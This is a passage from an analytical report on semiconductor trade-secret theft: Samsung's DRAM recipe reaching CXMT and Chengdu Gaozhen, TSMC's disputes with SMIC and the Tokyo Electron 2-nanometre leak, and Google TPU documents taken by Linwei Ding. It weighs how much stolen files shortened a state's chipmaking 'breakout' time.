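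Park's notes filled twelve sheets, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. That is about fifty steps per sheet. Micron's traveler for a comparable generation of DRAM had 360 pages. Page counts are a crude comparison, but a line or two per step has room only for the step's name, the machine and perhaps the most important conditions. Other documents or people had to supply the full settings and tolerances. Other documents certainly existed. In 2022, investigators looking into a different leak found a file on a server with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors also say that Kim brought technical data on seven critical processes.

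CXMT already had its own recipe, which Jeon described as poor. According to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, it grew from 536 steps to 615 after a Korean specialist arrived. 이 describes the specialist as an expert in ion implantation, while 채 credits the 615-step version to Park, a process architect. They may well mean the same person. The order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. Prosecutors treat the sudden growth as a sign that Samsung's recipe had reached CXMT. Jeon told the court that he had only suspected this, but he admitted that his colleague had told him to take special care to keep the new version secure.

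In 2018, CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won's worth of machines at once, enough to equip a production line to its target capacity. A company that doubted its process would have reason to buy in stages, because a changed step may need a different machine. Jeon testified that no one would place such an order without a recipe that was sure to work, and that he became "100 per cent" convinced then that the recipe was Samsung's.

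He is not an ideal witness, because by his own account he never worked with anything finer than a 40-nanometre process at Samsung and knows nothing about the 18-nanometre one. He also denied the charges throughout his first trial and began to confess on appeal, where cooperation could shorten his sentence. But equipment spending was his profession, so his reading of the 2018 order is worth more than his opinion of the recipe.

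### The convictions

Korean courts have convicted both Kim and Jeon. Their cases overlapped, and several of the sentences changed on appeal.

| Date | Defendant | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kim | Seoul Central District Court | Seven years, fine of 200 million won |
| July 2025 | Kim | Seoul High Court | Six years, same fine |
| February 2026 | Kim | Supreme Court | Returned to the High Court |
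| 22 April 2026 | Jeon | Seoul Central District Court | Seven years |
| 23 April 2026 | Kim | Seoul High Court, retrial | Six years and four months, same fine |
| 22 October 2026 | Jeon | Seoul High Court | Five years |

DigiTimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* covers Kim's first sentence. The High Court shortened it partly because Kim had cooperated with the prosecution, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025), and partly because Kim had not directly taken part in leaking some of the core technology, according to the Miami Herald. The Supreme Court then ruled that leaking a trade secret and using it are separate crimes, and that the lower courts had wrongly merged them. Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'* describes the retrial, which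 added four months. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years.

In Jeon's case, the High Court took into account that he had gathered information about equipment spending but had not worked directly on development. It also gave him credit for testifying in other CXMT cases. Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

In December 2025, prosecutors announced that they had indicted ten people, five of them in custody. The ten included Jeon, whom prosecutors had indicted that May, according to *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee, 2026), and three members of CXMT's second development team, whom they had indicted in October. Most of the defendants other than Jeon say they did not know the recipe was obtained illegally. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

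The judgments establish more than the American case against Jinhua, which ended in an acquittal. The district court found that Jeon knew of the leak and had used Samsung's technology at CXMT. But a criminal court does not need to decide how many months a stolen document saved, so most of the evidence on that still comes from the prosecutors.

### The 98.2 per cent match

Prosecutors compared CXMT's material with Samsung's and found a match of 98.2 per cent. In reporting the announcement, Diep Anh does not say which documents they compared or what they counted as a match, and the figure's significance depends on both. If they compared Park's notes with the original, the figure would show that Park copied accurately, but not what the factory did with the notes.

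If the prosecutors compared the recipe CXMT used in production, the match would be much stronger evidence of copying, because only about eleven of roughly 600 steps would differ. It would still matter whether they compared the machine settings or just the names and order of the steps. All makers of this kind of memory deposit layers, print patterns, etch and clean in broadly similar sequences, so part of the match would have arisen without copying. Identical temperatures and gas flows across hundreds of steps would be very hard to explain innocently.

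The growth of CXMT's recipe from 536 steps to 615 is in some ways better evidence, because it shows a change at a particular point in the project. The change could also be innocent, since an experienced specialist might have added the missing steps from knowledge of how such a process should work. The instruction to guard the new version fits either explanation, but together with the handwritten notes and the photographs it supports the prosecutors' case.

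The prosecutors say CXMT also obtained process technology from SK hynix, Samsung's Korean rival, through a subcontractor in June 2020, about two years after the big equipment order. If so, CXMT was still looking for outside help even though, by Jeon's account, it had long had a complete recipe. It may have been solving problems in its existing process or preparing for the next one.

### Why a recipe does not transfer unchanged

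The recipe for etching the deep, narrow hole for a memory cell's capacitor gives the gases, pressure, electrical power and time that are right for one machine. In another company's machine, the chamber has a different shape, the gas enters at different points and the wafer sits at a slightly different temperature, so the same settings may produce a hole that is too shallow or too wide at the top. Engineers at the new factory have to find settings that reproduce the original result. They can do this much faster if they know the depth and width the original factory aimed for than if they have only its settings.

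An error in one step also affects later ones. A hole that is slightly too wide needs more material to fill it, and the resulting surface may not be flat enough for the next layer. Even two machines of the same model behave a little differently, and both change as their parts wear.

Small losses at each step compound over the whole process. Suppose, as a simplification, that every step spoils the same share of dies and that the failures are independent. If a fraction *p* of the dies survives each step, the yield after 615 steps is *p* to the power of 615. When 99.9 per cent survive each step, the yield is about 54 per cent. At 99.98 per cent, it is about 88 per cent. Most of the work of improving a factory is finding and removing losses of this size, and a recipe written for other machines can't contain them.

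CXMT's real yields may have been in this range. According to an anonymous post in the online forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Counterpoint Research put the 2024 yield of CXMT's main process at about 52 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the three leading companies' newer processes. The post is weak evidence, but CXMT's accounts from the same period also suggest that production was still expensive.

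A thief who buys the same machines as the victim can avoid much of the work of adapting the recipe. Park's notes included details of the equipment, and Jeon knew what it took to equip a Samsung factory. CXMT could therefore have chosen its machines to suit the recipe, which would also make the 2018 order less risky. But buying the same machines depends on foreign suppliers, and Jinhua lost its foreign suppliers. Kim's co-defendant Bang, who worked for a Samsung partner company, conspired with him to give CXMT a chip-equipment supplier's technical design data. Such data would be useful to anyone who expected to have to build the machines.

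### Qimonda's documents and the people who could use them

CXMT's managers have given a different account of where their technology came from. They once said publicly that they had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of the technical documents of Qimonda, a German DRAM company that went bankrupt in 2009. In December 2019, CXMT also licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents from the Canadian-owned company Polaris, which had bought about 7,000 patents and applications for about 30 million euros.

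The most valuable part was the buried wordline. A wordline is the wire that switches on a row of memory cells, and Qimonda sank it into a trench in the silicon, which reduced the cell's area by a quarter and helped the cell hold its charge. CXMT inherited this cell at 46 nanometres and then worked towards much smaller dimensions. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all use the same basic arrangement, with a buried wordline and a capacitor stacked above it.

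Wang and colleagues treat Qimonda as the foundation of CXMT's technology, while the Korean prosecutors attribute the 18-nanometre process to Samsung. Both can be largely right. CXMT could have learned from Qimonda's files how the cell worked and why, but Qimonda collapsed in 2009 and could not have left instructions for making it at 18 nanometres. CXMT's cells are of the same general type as Samsung's, so many of Samsung's steps would have suited CXMT's chip. It is hard to say how much time the stolen recipe saved, because CXMT had lawful access to part of the same knowledge. A state in breakout could do without the patent licence, which itself saved little engineering time because it gives permission to use an invention but contains little about how to manufacture it at a good yield.

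CXMT also hired people with experience in the memory industry. Karl-Heinz Kuesters had led early-stage technology development at the German company Qimonda, including work on the stacked capacitor. As a consultant in Hefei, he could advise CXMT's engineers on which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to take a cell from the laboratory to volume production. Ping Er-xuan had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. Dozens of Korean engineers reportedly worked at CXMT, and it also recruited in Taiwan.

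CXMT offered the Koreans at least double their previous salary after tax, according to 채, and prosecutors say members of the second development team received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years. Chinese companies have especially sought engineers with 20 or 30 years of experience who are close to retirement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Recent Leakage of Semiconductor Technology from China All D-RAM*. Such engineers know how to adjust a recipe when the measurements come out wrong, and have seen many of the faults a new factory will have.

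Jeon said at the first trial that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, without the notebook, and on appeal that they could not. He had an interest in giving both answers. A group of specialists could probably remember the order of the main steps and the reasons for them, and each would know the important settings in their own area. They are less likely to have remembered hundreds of exact values, or to have agreed on them. The notebook would have saved them from testing many plausible alternatives. But without the specialists, twelve sheets of notes would have been of limited use to a company with no laboratory.

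### CXMT's seven years

In 2023, CXMT became the first Chinese company, and the fourth in the world, to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. This was seven years after CXMT was founded and Park copied the recipe, whereas Samsung had needed five years to develop the process.

The theft may still have saved CXMT time. Samsung began its five years with working factories, experienced staff and the previous generation of the same product, while CXMT had to build all of that. A fair comparison would be with a new company that had the same money and engineers but no stolen recipe, and no such company exists.

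If Jeon is right that CXMT would have placed the 2018 order only with a recipe it trusted, then CXMT had such a recipe within about two years of its founding. A new company would normally need much longer, so the stolen material and the people who could interpret it probably saved years at this stage. CXMT then spent about five more of the seven years installing machines, tuning them and getting the product into mass production. The market or financing may have caused some of that delay.

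CXMT's first years of mass production were inefficient. Its gross margin in 2023 was minus 113 per cent, meaning it spent about 213 yuan making every 100 yuan's worth of memory it sold. The margin was still slightly negative in 2024 and reached 38 per cent in 2025. By then CXMT had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan (roughly $5.5 billion at recent exchange rates), about five times the development cost it supposedly saved through the theft. But the losses include the cost of factories and machines, and low memory prices can produce a loss even at a good yield. A state in breakout would not mind losing money, but it would care about wasted wafers and idle machines.

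CXMT has since become very profitable, earning 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the worldwide memory shortage and estimate that each bit of CXMT's current DDR5 memory still costs over 30 per cent more to make than the leaders'. They also estimate that at the end of 2025, nine years after the theft, only about 5,000 of CXMT's roughly 265,000 wafers a month went into HBM, the product that matters most for AI. That may partly reflect a commercial choice, because ordinary DRAM has been so profitable. They expect the figure to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026.

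The 18-nanometre process was the first generation of the so-called 10-nanometre class, and by 2022 Samsung was already planning to mass-produce the fifth in 2023. The Korean export-import bank's research institute estimated at the time that CXMT was more than five years behind.

The prosecutors' financial figures need some caution too. They estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won of revenue in 2024, or about $3.4 billion at the exchange rate Diep Anh uses. CXMT's entire revenue that year was about $3.3 billion, so the prosecutors seem to have assumed that Samsung would have made nearly all of CXMT's sales, or that CXMT's output also pushed down prices. The authorities also disagree on what the process cost to develop, which prosecutors in the CXMT case put at 1.6 trillion won and the police who investigated Chengdu Gaozhen put at 2.2 trillion.

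### Chengdu Gaozhen's fifteen months

Choi Jinseog, a former Samsung executive who later became a vice president at SK hynix, founded Chengdu Gaozhen in 2020 with 400 billion won from a Chinese local government. The company set out to make 20-nanometre-class DRAM, a generation older than the process in the CXMT case. Seoul police say Choi built the plant in January 2021 and produced pilot wafers in April 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Core National Semiconductor Technology Leaked to China*. The police allege that Oh, a former senior Samsung researcher who became Chengdu Gaozhen's head of process design, brought Samsung's technology to the company and played a key part in designing the factory.

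About fifteen months passed between the plant and the pilot wafers. Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, the leak cut development from the usual four to five years to a year and a half. That figure probably differs from the fifteen months because it is counted from a different starting point. Prosecutors date the transfer of the technology to around September 2020, nineteen months before the pilot wafers. September 2020 is the more relevant starting point for breakout, but counting from then still leaves out the time Choi needed to find investors and recruit staff.

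Choi denies the charges. He was already on trial in another case when a Seoul court ordered his detention over the 20-nanometre technology in September 2024, the Taipei Times reports. Prosecutors indicted him and Oh later that month, and Chengdu Gaozhen is also a defendant. At the trial's fourteenth hearing, in September 2025, the court heard witnesses behind closed doors to protect Samsung's secrets.

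The other trial, in Suwon, concerns an alleged plan to build a replica of a Samsung factory in the Chinese city of Xi'an. Prosecutors accuse Choi of stealing a plant's blueprints and data on the conditions inside its cleanrooms, which strongly affect yield. If he did, he evidently thought a manufacturing process would work best in a copy of the plant it came from.

If the dates are correct, Chengdu Gaozhen produced a pilot wafer quickly. Engineers run a pilot wafer through the whole process to test whether the transistors switch and the cells hold their charge, and they can learn a lot even if hardly any complete chip on it works. Volume production requires thousands of wafers a month with a high and steady yield. The four to five years in the prosecutors' comparison are for developing a process, but it is uncertain whether that period ends with a first pilot wafer or with a process ready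 for the factory. If it ends with a factory-ready process, the comparison exaggerates the time saved.

The normal period may also be the wrong baseline. Samsung had to invent its 20-nanometre process, but by 2020 the industry had long since solved the main problems, and equipment makers could sell machines known to be suitable. Even without stolen documents, a latecomer would have taken less time than Samsung did.

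Choi also had inside knowledge of both Samsung and SK hynix, and many Korean specialists moved to the company. Their experience accounted for part of its speed, but the authorities' figures do not separate this from the effect of the documents. Prosecutors have little reason to separate the two, since they regard the recruitment as how the secrets left Samsung. Police booked about 30 of the specialists, in addition to Choi and Oh, and investigated whether anyone had recruited them illegally.

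The budget suggests the company was far from volume production. The 400 billion won from the local government was about a quarter of what CXMT spent on a single order of machines in 2018. Unless Choi had much more money from elsewhere, this money could pay for a pilot line but hardly for a competitive DRAM factory.

Chengdu Gaozhen reached pilot wafers in a year and a half, fairly close to the two years or so that CXMT seems to have needed for a recipe it could trust. On the prosecutors' baseline, Chengdu Gaozhen would have saved two and a half to three and a half years of process development. That figure is better read as an upper limit on what the documents alone saved, because the engineers and the age of the process must account for some of the saving. CXMT still had about five years of work ahead at the corresponding stage, and Chengdu Gaozhen's pilot wafers are no evidence that it could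 have done that work faster.

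## Leaks from TSMC to SMIC and to Tokyo Electron

CXMT has made memory with the disputed recipe for only a few years. The record is much longer for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Chinese contract manufacturer that TSMC first sued in 2003 for copying its logic processes. SMIC now makes processors for Huawei's AI accelerators, so its history is more relevant to the breakout problem than any memory company's. A California jury found that SMIC had taken TSMC's secrets, and SMIC paid for them and went on using them. More recently, a marketing employee of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking machines, collected files on TSMC's 2-nanometre process and went to prison for it. Both court cases were about manufacturing secrets rather than stolen chip designs.

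### TSMC's lawsuits against SMIC

Richard Chang ran a Taiwanese chipmaker until TSMC bought it in 1999, and founded SMIC the next year, according to InternetNews' *TSMC Accuses Chinese Rival of Pirating*. By the end of 2003, SMIC had three factories in Shanghai, a fourth under construction in Beijing, and customers such as Toshiba and Infineon. That December, TSMC sued SMIC in a federal court in California. TSMC (2003) said SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets.

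TSMC's complaint included an email that prosecutors in Taiwan had seized. In it, an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows, along with the process targets and the types of equipment, explaining that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". A process flow is the list of steps in a recipe, and the targets are the results each step should produce. The officer evidently knew that a new factory also needs the targets to adapt the recipe to its own machines.

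The Register's *TSMC files ‘verification’ of SMIC spy claim* (2004) reported that in March 2004, TSMC added sworn statements by former SMIC engineers to its suit against SMIC. One of them estimated that SMIC had copied 90 per cent of its 0.18-micron (180-nanometre) logic process from TSMC. Others said that SMIC staff used the code name "BKM1", for "Best Known Method 1", to disguise the source of the information. Like the 98.2 per cent match in the CXMT case, the 90 per cent figure means little unless we know what the witness counted. SMIC said the suit had no merit.

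TSMC also bought an SMIC-made chip on the open market and examined it. TSMC reported that the chip's features were strikingly similar to its own and little like those in a chip from Chartered Semiconductor, the only company reported to have licensed a 0.18-micron logic process to SMIC. If SMIC had been using only the process it had licensed, its chip should have looked like Chartered's. But the comparison could not show whether the similarities came from stolen documents or from the memories of a hundred former TSMC employees.

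The federal judge sent the trade-secret claims to the state courts in April 2004 without considering their merits, according to TSMC (2004). The companies settled in January 2005. TSMC (2005) announced that SMIC had agreed to pay $175 million over six years and that the two companies had licensed their patents to each other until the end of 2010. TSMC promised not to sue over the specific thefts it had alleged, but SMIC acknowledged that the settlement gave it no licence to use TSMC's trade secrets.

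TSMC sued SMIC again in August 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the settlement and was using TSMC's secrets in products at 0.13 micron and below. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* quotes the complaint as saying that SMIC had copied documents "typographical error for typographical error". Shared misspellings are good evidence of copying because engineers working independently are unlikely to make the same ones, though they may well choose the same temperature.

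The trial began in September 2009. The jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 questions about trade secrets. It also rejected SMIC's counterclaim that TSMC had broken the 2005 settlement, according to *Litigator of the Week* (Longstreth, 2009). TSMC's lawyer then asked for up to $2 billion, which Longstreth expected would put SMIC out of business. The companies settled within a week of the verdict, before the jury decided on damages.

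### What SMIC paid and what it kept

SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $200 million in cash. It had already paid $135 million under the first settlement (TSMC, 2009). SMIC also gave TSMC about 8 per cent of its shares and a warrant to buy more. The 8 per cent stake was worth roughly $88 million at the time, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SMIC, TSMC drop swords; SMIC’s Chang out, Huahong NEC’s Wang in* (2009). Chang resigned as SMIC's chief executive.

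The cash and shares add up to about $423 million. SMIC's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2009, puts its research and development spending from 2005 to 2009 at $533 million, so the two settlements cost SMIC about four-fifths as much as five years of research and development. This suggests that the theft was a bad deal commercially, especially for a company that lost money in each of those years. The comparison doesn't measure what the secrets were worth, because SMIC was also paying to avoid a verdict that might have destroyed it.

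SMIC (2009) said that its agreement with TSMC allowed it to keep using the disputed trade secrets, subject to confidentiality restrictions, and that it expected no disruption to its production. TSMC said the agreement fully protected its secrets. Both descriptions can be true if SMIC could use the secrets in its own factories but not pass them on.

Six years of litigation never forced SMIC to give up what it had learned. TSMC had leverage only because SMIC sold chips abroad, had listed its shares in New York and could not risk losing in an American court. A state in breakout would probably be far less vulnerable to a lawsuit.

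### SMIC's distance from TSMC

In 2003 TSMC and SMIC were fighting over a 180-nanometre process that SMIC had allegedly copied. TSMC had been preparing customers for 90-nanometre chips since early 2001. Because the 130-nanometre generation came in between, the disputed process was two generations behind the newest one TSMC was developing, or roughly four to five years at the industry's usual pace.

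By November 2009 SMIC was offering processes down to 45 nanometres, nearly matching the 40-nanometre chips TSMC was already selling. But a contract manufacturer may offer a process well before it can make large volumes at a good yield, so SMIC was probably further behind TSMC than this comparison suggests.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimates that SMIC was about five years behind in advanced logic. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, called N+2, shipped in 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7-nanometre process shipped in 2018. The gap was therefore about as large as it had been twenty years earlier.

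The stolen material probably helped SMIC. The company went from its founding to three factories and well-known customers in less than four years, which is fast, and it has since kept pace with a leader that several established manufacturers stopped trying to follow. But it also had a licensed process from Chartered, experienced staff from TSMC and, in those years, access to foreign machines, and the records don't show how much each of these contributed. Copying a process that TSMC already had did not give SMIC the next one. Patel and colleagues also credit export controls with slowing China's recent progress, so SMIC's skill doesn't fully explain the gap in 2023.

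A five-year-old process may be good enough for a breakout. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had already run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's accelerators on N+2 and a slightly finer process. They also mention rumours of poor yields, especially on large dies such as those in accelerators.

### The resemblance at 7 nanometres

In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining chip made by SMIC and reported that SMIC's 7-nanometre process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. Many people saw this as a sign that SMIC had stolen from TSMC again. The 2009 settlement would not have covered such a theft, since neither company had a 7-nanometre process then.

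In a teardown, analysts cut through a chip and examine it under a microscope to see what the factory built. They can measure the transistor spacing, wire width and number of layers, and identify the materials. From these measurements, they can tell quite reliably whether two factories were aiming for the same structure.

Measurements of a finished chip reveal much less about how the factory made it than about its structure. Engineers can't determine the gas pressure or etching time from the depth of a trench, because two machines can produce the same trench with different settings. Factories also deposit many temporary layers that they later remove, and these may leave little trace. Examining a working chip under a microscope also can't reveal the yield, because it doesn't show how many other chips failed.

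A teardown is even weaker evidence of where the knowledge came from, because SMIC could have arrived at the same structure by any of three routes. TSMC's 7-nanometre chips were in millions of phones, so SMIC could have bought some and measured them, as TechInsights did. It could also have taken its targets from stolen documents or hired people who already knew them.

Some of the resemblance might have arisen without copying. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used deep ultraviolet machines, the same general type that SMIC has, and these machines can print such fine patterns only by dividing them among several exposures. Engineers facing the same limits often choose similar solutions. A contract manufacturer also has a commercial reason to stay close to TSMC's dimensions, because customers can then adapt their existing designs with less work. Neither reason would explain a match in details that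 serve no purpose, so such a match would suggest copying.

People who doubt the theft explanation usually point to staff who moved between the firms, above all Liang Mong-song. Liang spent 17 years at TSMC and was a senior research director there when he left in 2009. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese law journal, reports that he observed a two-year ban on working for competitors, received shares worth NT$46 million in return, and then joined Samsung. TSMC persuaded a court to bar him from working at Samsung until the end of 2015, on the grounds that he could not help disclosing what he knew. SMIC made him co-chief executive in 2017.

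章 explains the reasoning behind such bans with the example of an engineer whose new team is about to repeat a serious mistake that the old team once made. Even a well-meaning engineer would speak up. A few such warnings could save a factory months of failed experiments without anyone needing to copy a file.

Liang's career explains SMIC's general competence well, but it explains a close match at 7 nanometres less well. Liang left TSMC nine years before it shipped that process, and so could not have learned its details there. Those details would have had to come from engineers who left later, measurements of TSMC's chips, or documents. No court has ruled on the question, and the resemblance alone cannot settle it.

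How closely SMIC's process matches TSMC's matters more for breakout time than how SMIC achieved the match. SMIC could print a stolen TSMC layout only if its design rules and transistors matched TSMC's, and a resemblance under the microscope is not enough to establish that. A process that was only similar would still save the thief some redesign, because the circuits would take up about the same area and the floor plan could stay largely the same.

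### How TSMC's 2-nanometre files reached Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming worked as a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. The company supplies TSMC with machines that etch patterns into wafers and machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. A modern process has many etching steps, and suppliers compete for each one. Chen wanted Tokyo Electron's machines to qualify for mass production at 2 nanometres, TSMC's newest generation.

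Over roughly two years, starting in late 2023, Chen kept asking former colleagues for confidential files. Two of them, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, gave him material they had access to through their work, and he photographed it. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), the files included secrets about the etching equipment used in 2-nanometre production, and Chen wanted Tokyo Electron to use them to evaluate and improve its own machines.

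章 adds some details from Taiwanese newspapers. While Chen still worked at TSMC, he reportedly logged in from home for about three minutes at a time, just short of the limit that set off an alarm, and took more than 400 photographs of 2-nanometre material with his phone. After he left, a colleague reportedly logged in for him at a Starbucks in Hsinchu while he photographed the screen page by page. t.media reports that investigators found no truth in the rumour of a coffee-shop deal to recruit the engineers, and that Chen paid them nothing and relied on their shared university ties. Both accounts are less reliable than the court's findings, but they can both be true if he took photographs in the café and made no deal there.

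TSMC discovered the leak itself. 章 describes, again from press reports, a system that records who opens which file, when, from where, on which device and for how long, and software that checks these records for unusual behaviour. The engineers had valid passwords and permission to see the files, and photographing a screen with a phone leaves no trace on the computer. TSMC apparently detected them because they turned the pages at a steady rhythm as they photographed them, whereas people reading a document for work skip around in it.

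TSMC filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Investigators carried out searches and interviews from 25 to 28 July, and prosecutors indicted Chen, Wu and Ko in August. In December, they also indicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan for failing to supervise Chen.

### The National Security Act and the judgment

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to punish theft of "national core key technologies" more severely than theft of ordinary trade secrets. The government published its first list of these technologies in December 2023. Item 19 covers manufacturing processes below 14 nanometres, including the gases, chemicals and equipment they require.

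The act treats taking such secrets for a foreign state or an organisation it controls as economic espionage, and taking them with the intention of using them abroad as a less serious offence. Prosecutors charged the Tokyo Electron defendants only with the lesser offence and did not claim that Chen was working for a government. As 章 explains, they also had no positive evidence that Tokyo Electron Taiwan took part in the theft. They charged the company under a provision that makes an employer liable for a crime committed in the course of its business unless it did its best to prevent the crime, and they argued that the company had only general rules and warnings in place.

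Prosecutors later found more TSMC files in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, and Chen Li-ming named another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, as the source of the files. The prosecutors filed further charges in January 2026, as Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) reports. That March, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court recorded in a detention order, *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定* (2026), that Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying the files and sending them to Chen Li-ming but denied breaking the National Security Act. He had promptly replaced his phone and work computer after learning of the investigation.

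Reports differ on what these later files contained. Focus Taiwan describes them as secrets of a 14-nanometre process. Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, writes that according to the ruling they concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which is still in development. The second version is more plausible because the court considered the technology critical to TSMC's lead, and it is unlikely to have said that about a generation that went into production around 2015. The confusion may come from the "14 nanometres" in the title of Item 19.

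The court gave its judgment on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Position | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Tokyo Electron Taiwan, formerly TSMC | 10 years | Supreme Court dismissed it on 30 July 2026 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC | 6 years | Supreme Court dismissed it on 30 July 2026 |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC | 3 years | None |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC | 2 years | None |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million, for destroying evidence | Pending at the end of July 2026 |
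| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended | None |

Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit saved no money when its fine was suspended, because it had to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury instead. It announced in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* covers the Supreme Court's decision.

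Chen Li-ming's sentence was long because the court counted five separate offences. Wu and Ko had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. Newsday (2026) reports that the judge said Chen's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance". TSMC told the court that its secrets had reached only Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent company, and Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties.

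### What etching data is good for

Transistors at 2 nanometres are made of thin sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped around each one. To make them, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and a second material, then etches away the second material from the side without damaging the silicon. A file on such a step might record how quickly and evenly a machine removes the material across the wafer, and what defects it leaves.

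None of this information helps with designing an AI accelerator. Nvidia and Apple can design chips for a TSMC process using its PDK and gate library, without its etching data. Someone who had all of Chen's photographs would still have to do all the design work for an accelerator.

Chen's files would be more useful to a company that makes etching machines, which is why he wanted them. This could matter in a breakout if foreign suppliers had cut off the state and domestic firms had to replace the foreign machines. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese factories often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic machine's makers can calibrate it against the foreign machine's results. TSMC's measurements could serve the same purpose for a chip generation that Chinese factories have not reached. The state would still need machines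 to print the patterns before etching them, and at 2 nanometres TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet machines to print the finest layers.

Equipment suppliers also learn a great deal legitimately. *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reports that Tokyo Electron's chief executive has said the company sees its customers' technology plans for the next ten years. About 40 per cent of its sales came from China at the time, though export controls kept some of its most advanced machines out of that market. A state seeking process secrets might therefore find a supplier's employees easier to approach than TSMC's own, but nobody has alleged that this happened here.

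### Other recent TSMC cases

In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager over 21 documents about manufacturing processes and materials. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* reports that he allegedly planned a materials-analysis company in China with a man prosecutors describe as a Chinese intelligence operative. The proposal, "Project Blue Ocean", included recruiting experienced TSMC engineers. TSMC noticed unusual activity and recovered all 21 documents, so the case doesn't show what a Chinese factory could have done with them. If the allegations are true, the planners wanted experienced engineers as well as documents, as CXMT did.

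Two court orders describe the files in other prosecutions. In the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定* (2025), the material concerns protective layers and their thickness, cleaning solutions, and quality indicators for TSMC's factories. The court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定* (2026) deals with a 0.13-micron process of a type used mainly for power-control chips. TSMC argued that a competitor with these files could copy what had worked for TSMC and greatly shorten its own learning curve. TSMC was seeking a secrecy order, so it had reason to stress the files' value. Still, its second lawsuit against SMIC began with the 0.13-micron generation, and twenty years later TSMC still considered a process of that generation worth protecting.

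## Processor designs taken from Google, Nvidia and AMD

The Micron, Samsung and TSMC files were mostly instructions for running a factory. A state with a factory but no modern accelerator would want a processor design, but such files appear in court cases much less often. The best documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied documents about the company's TPU in 2022 and 2023. Hackers have also taken processor files from Nvidia, AMD and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, and some of those files may have been closer to a finished design than Google's. Nobody has publicly identified a working chip made from any of them.

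### Linwei Ding and his two companies

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that lets GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded internal documents to a personal cloud account for about a year. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial dealt with only 105 of them, which prosecutors considered trade secrets.

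Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered to make Ding chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Rongshu wanted to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs. Ding spent the following winter in China and helped the company look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google about either job.

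Zhisuan planned to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among the thousands of chips in a data centre. In November 2023 Ding sent colleagues a document about Google's platform of ten thousand accelerator cards. The document claimed that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". A company can do this without designing a chip, by buying accelerators and copying the way Google connects and manages them. That was also much closer to Ding's own work than chip design.

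The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that Ding later intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and with research into custom machine-learning chips. The account does not suggest that work on such a chip had begun.

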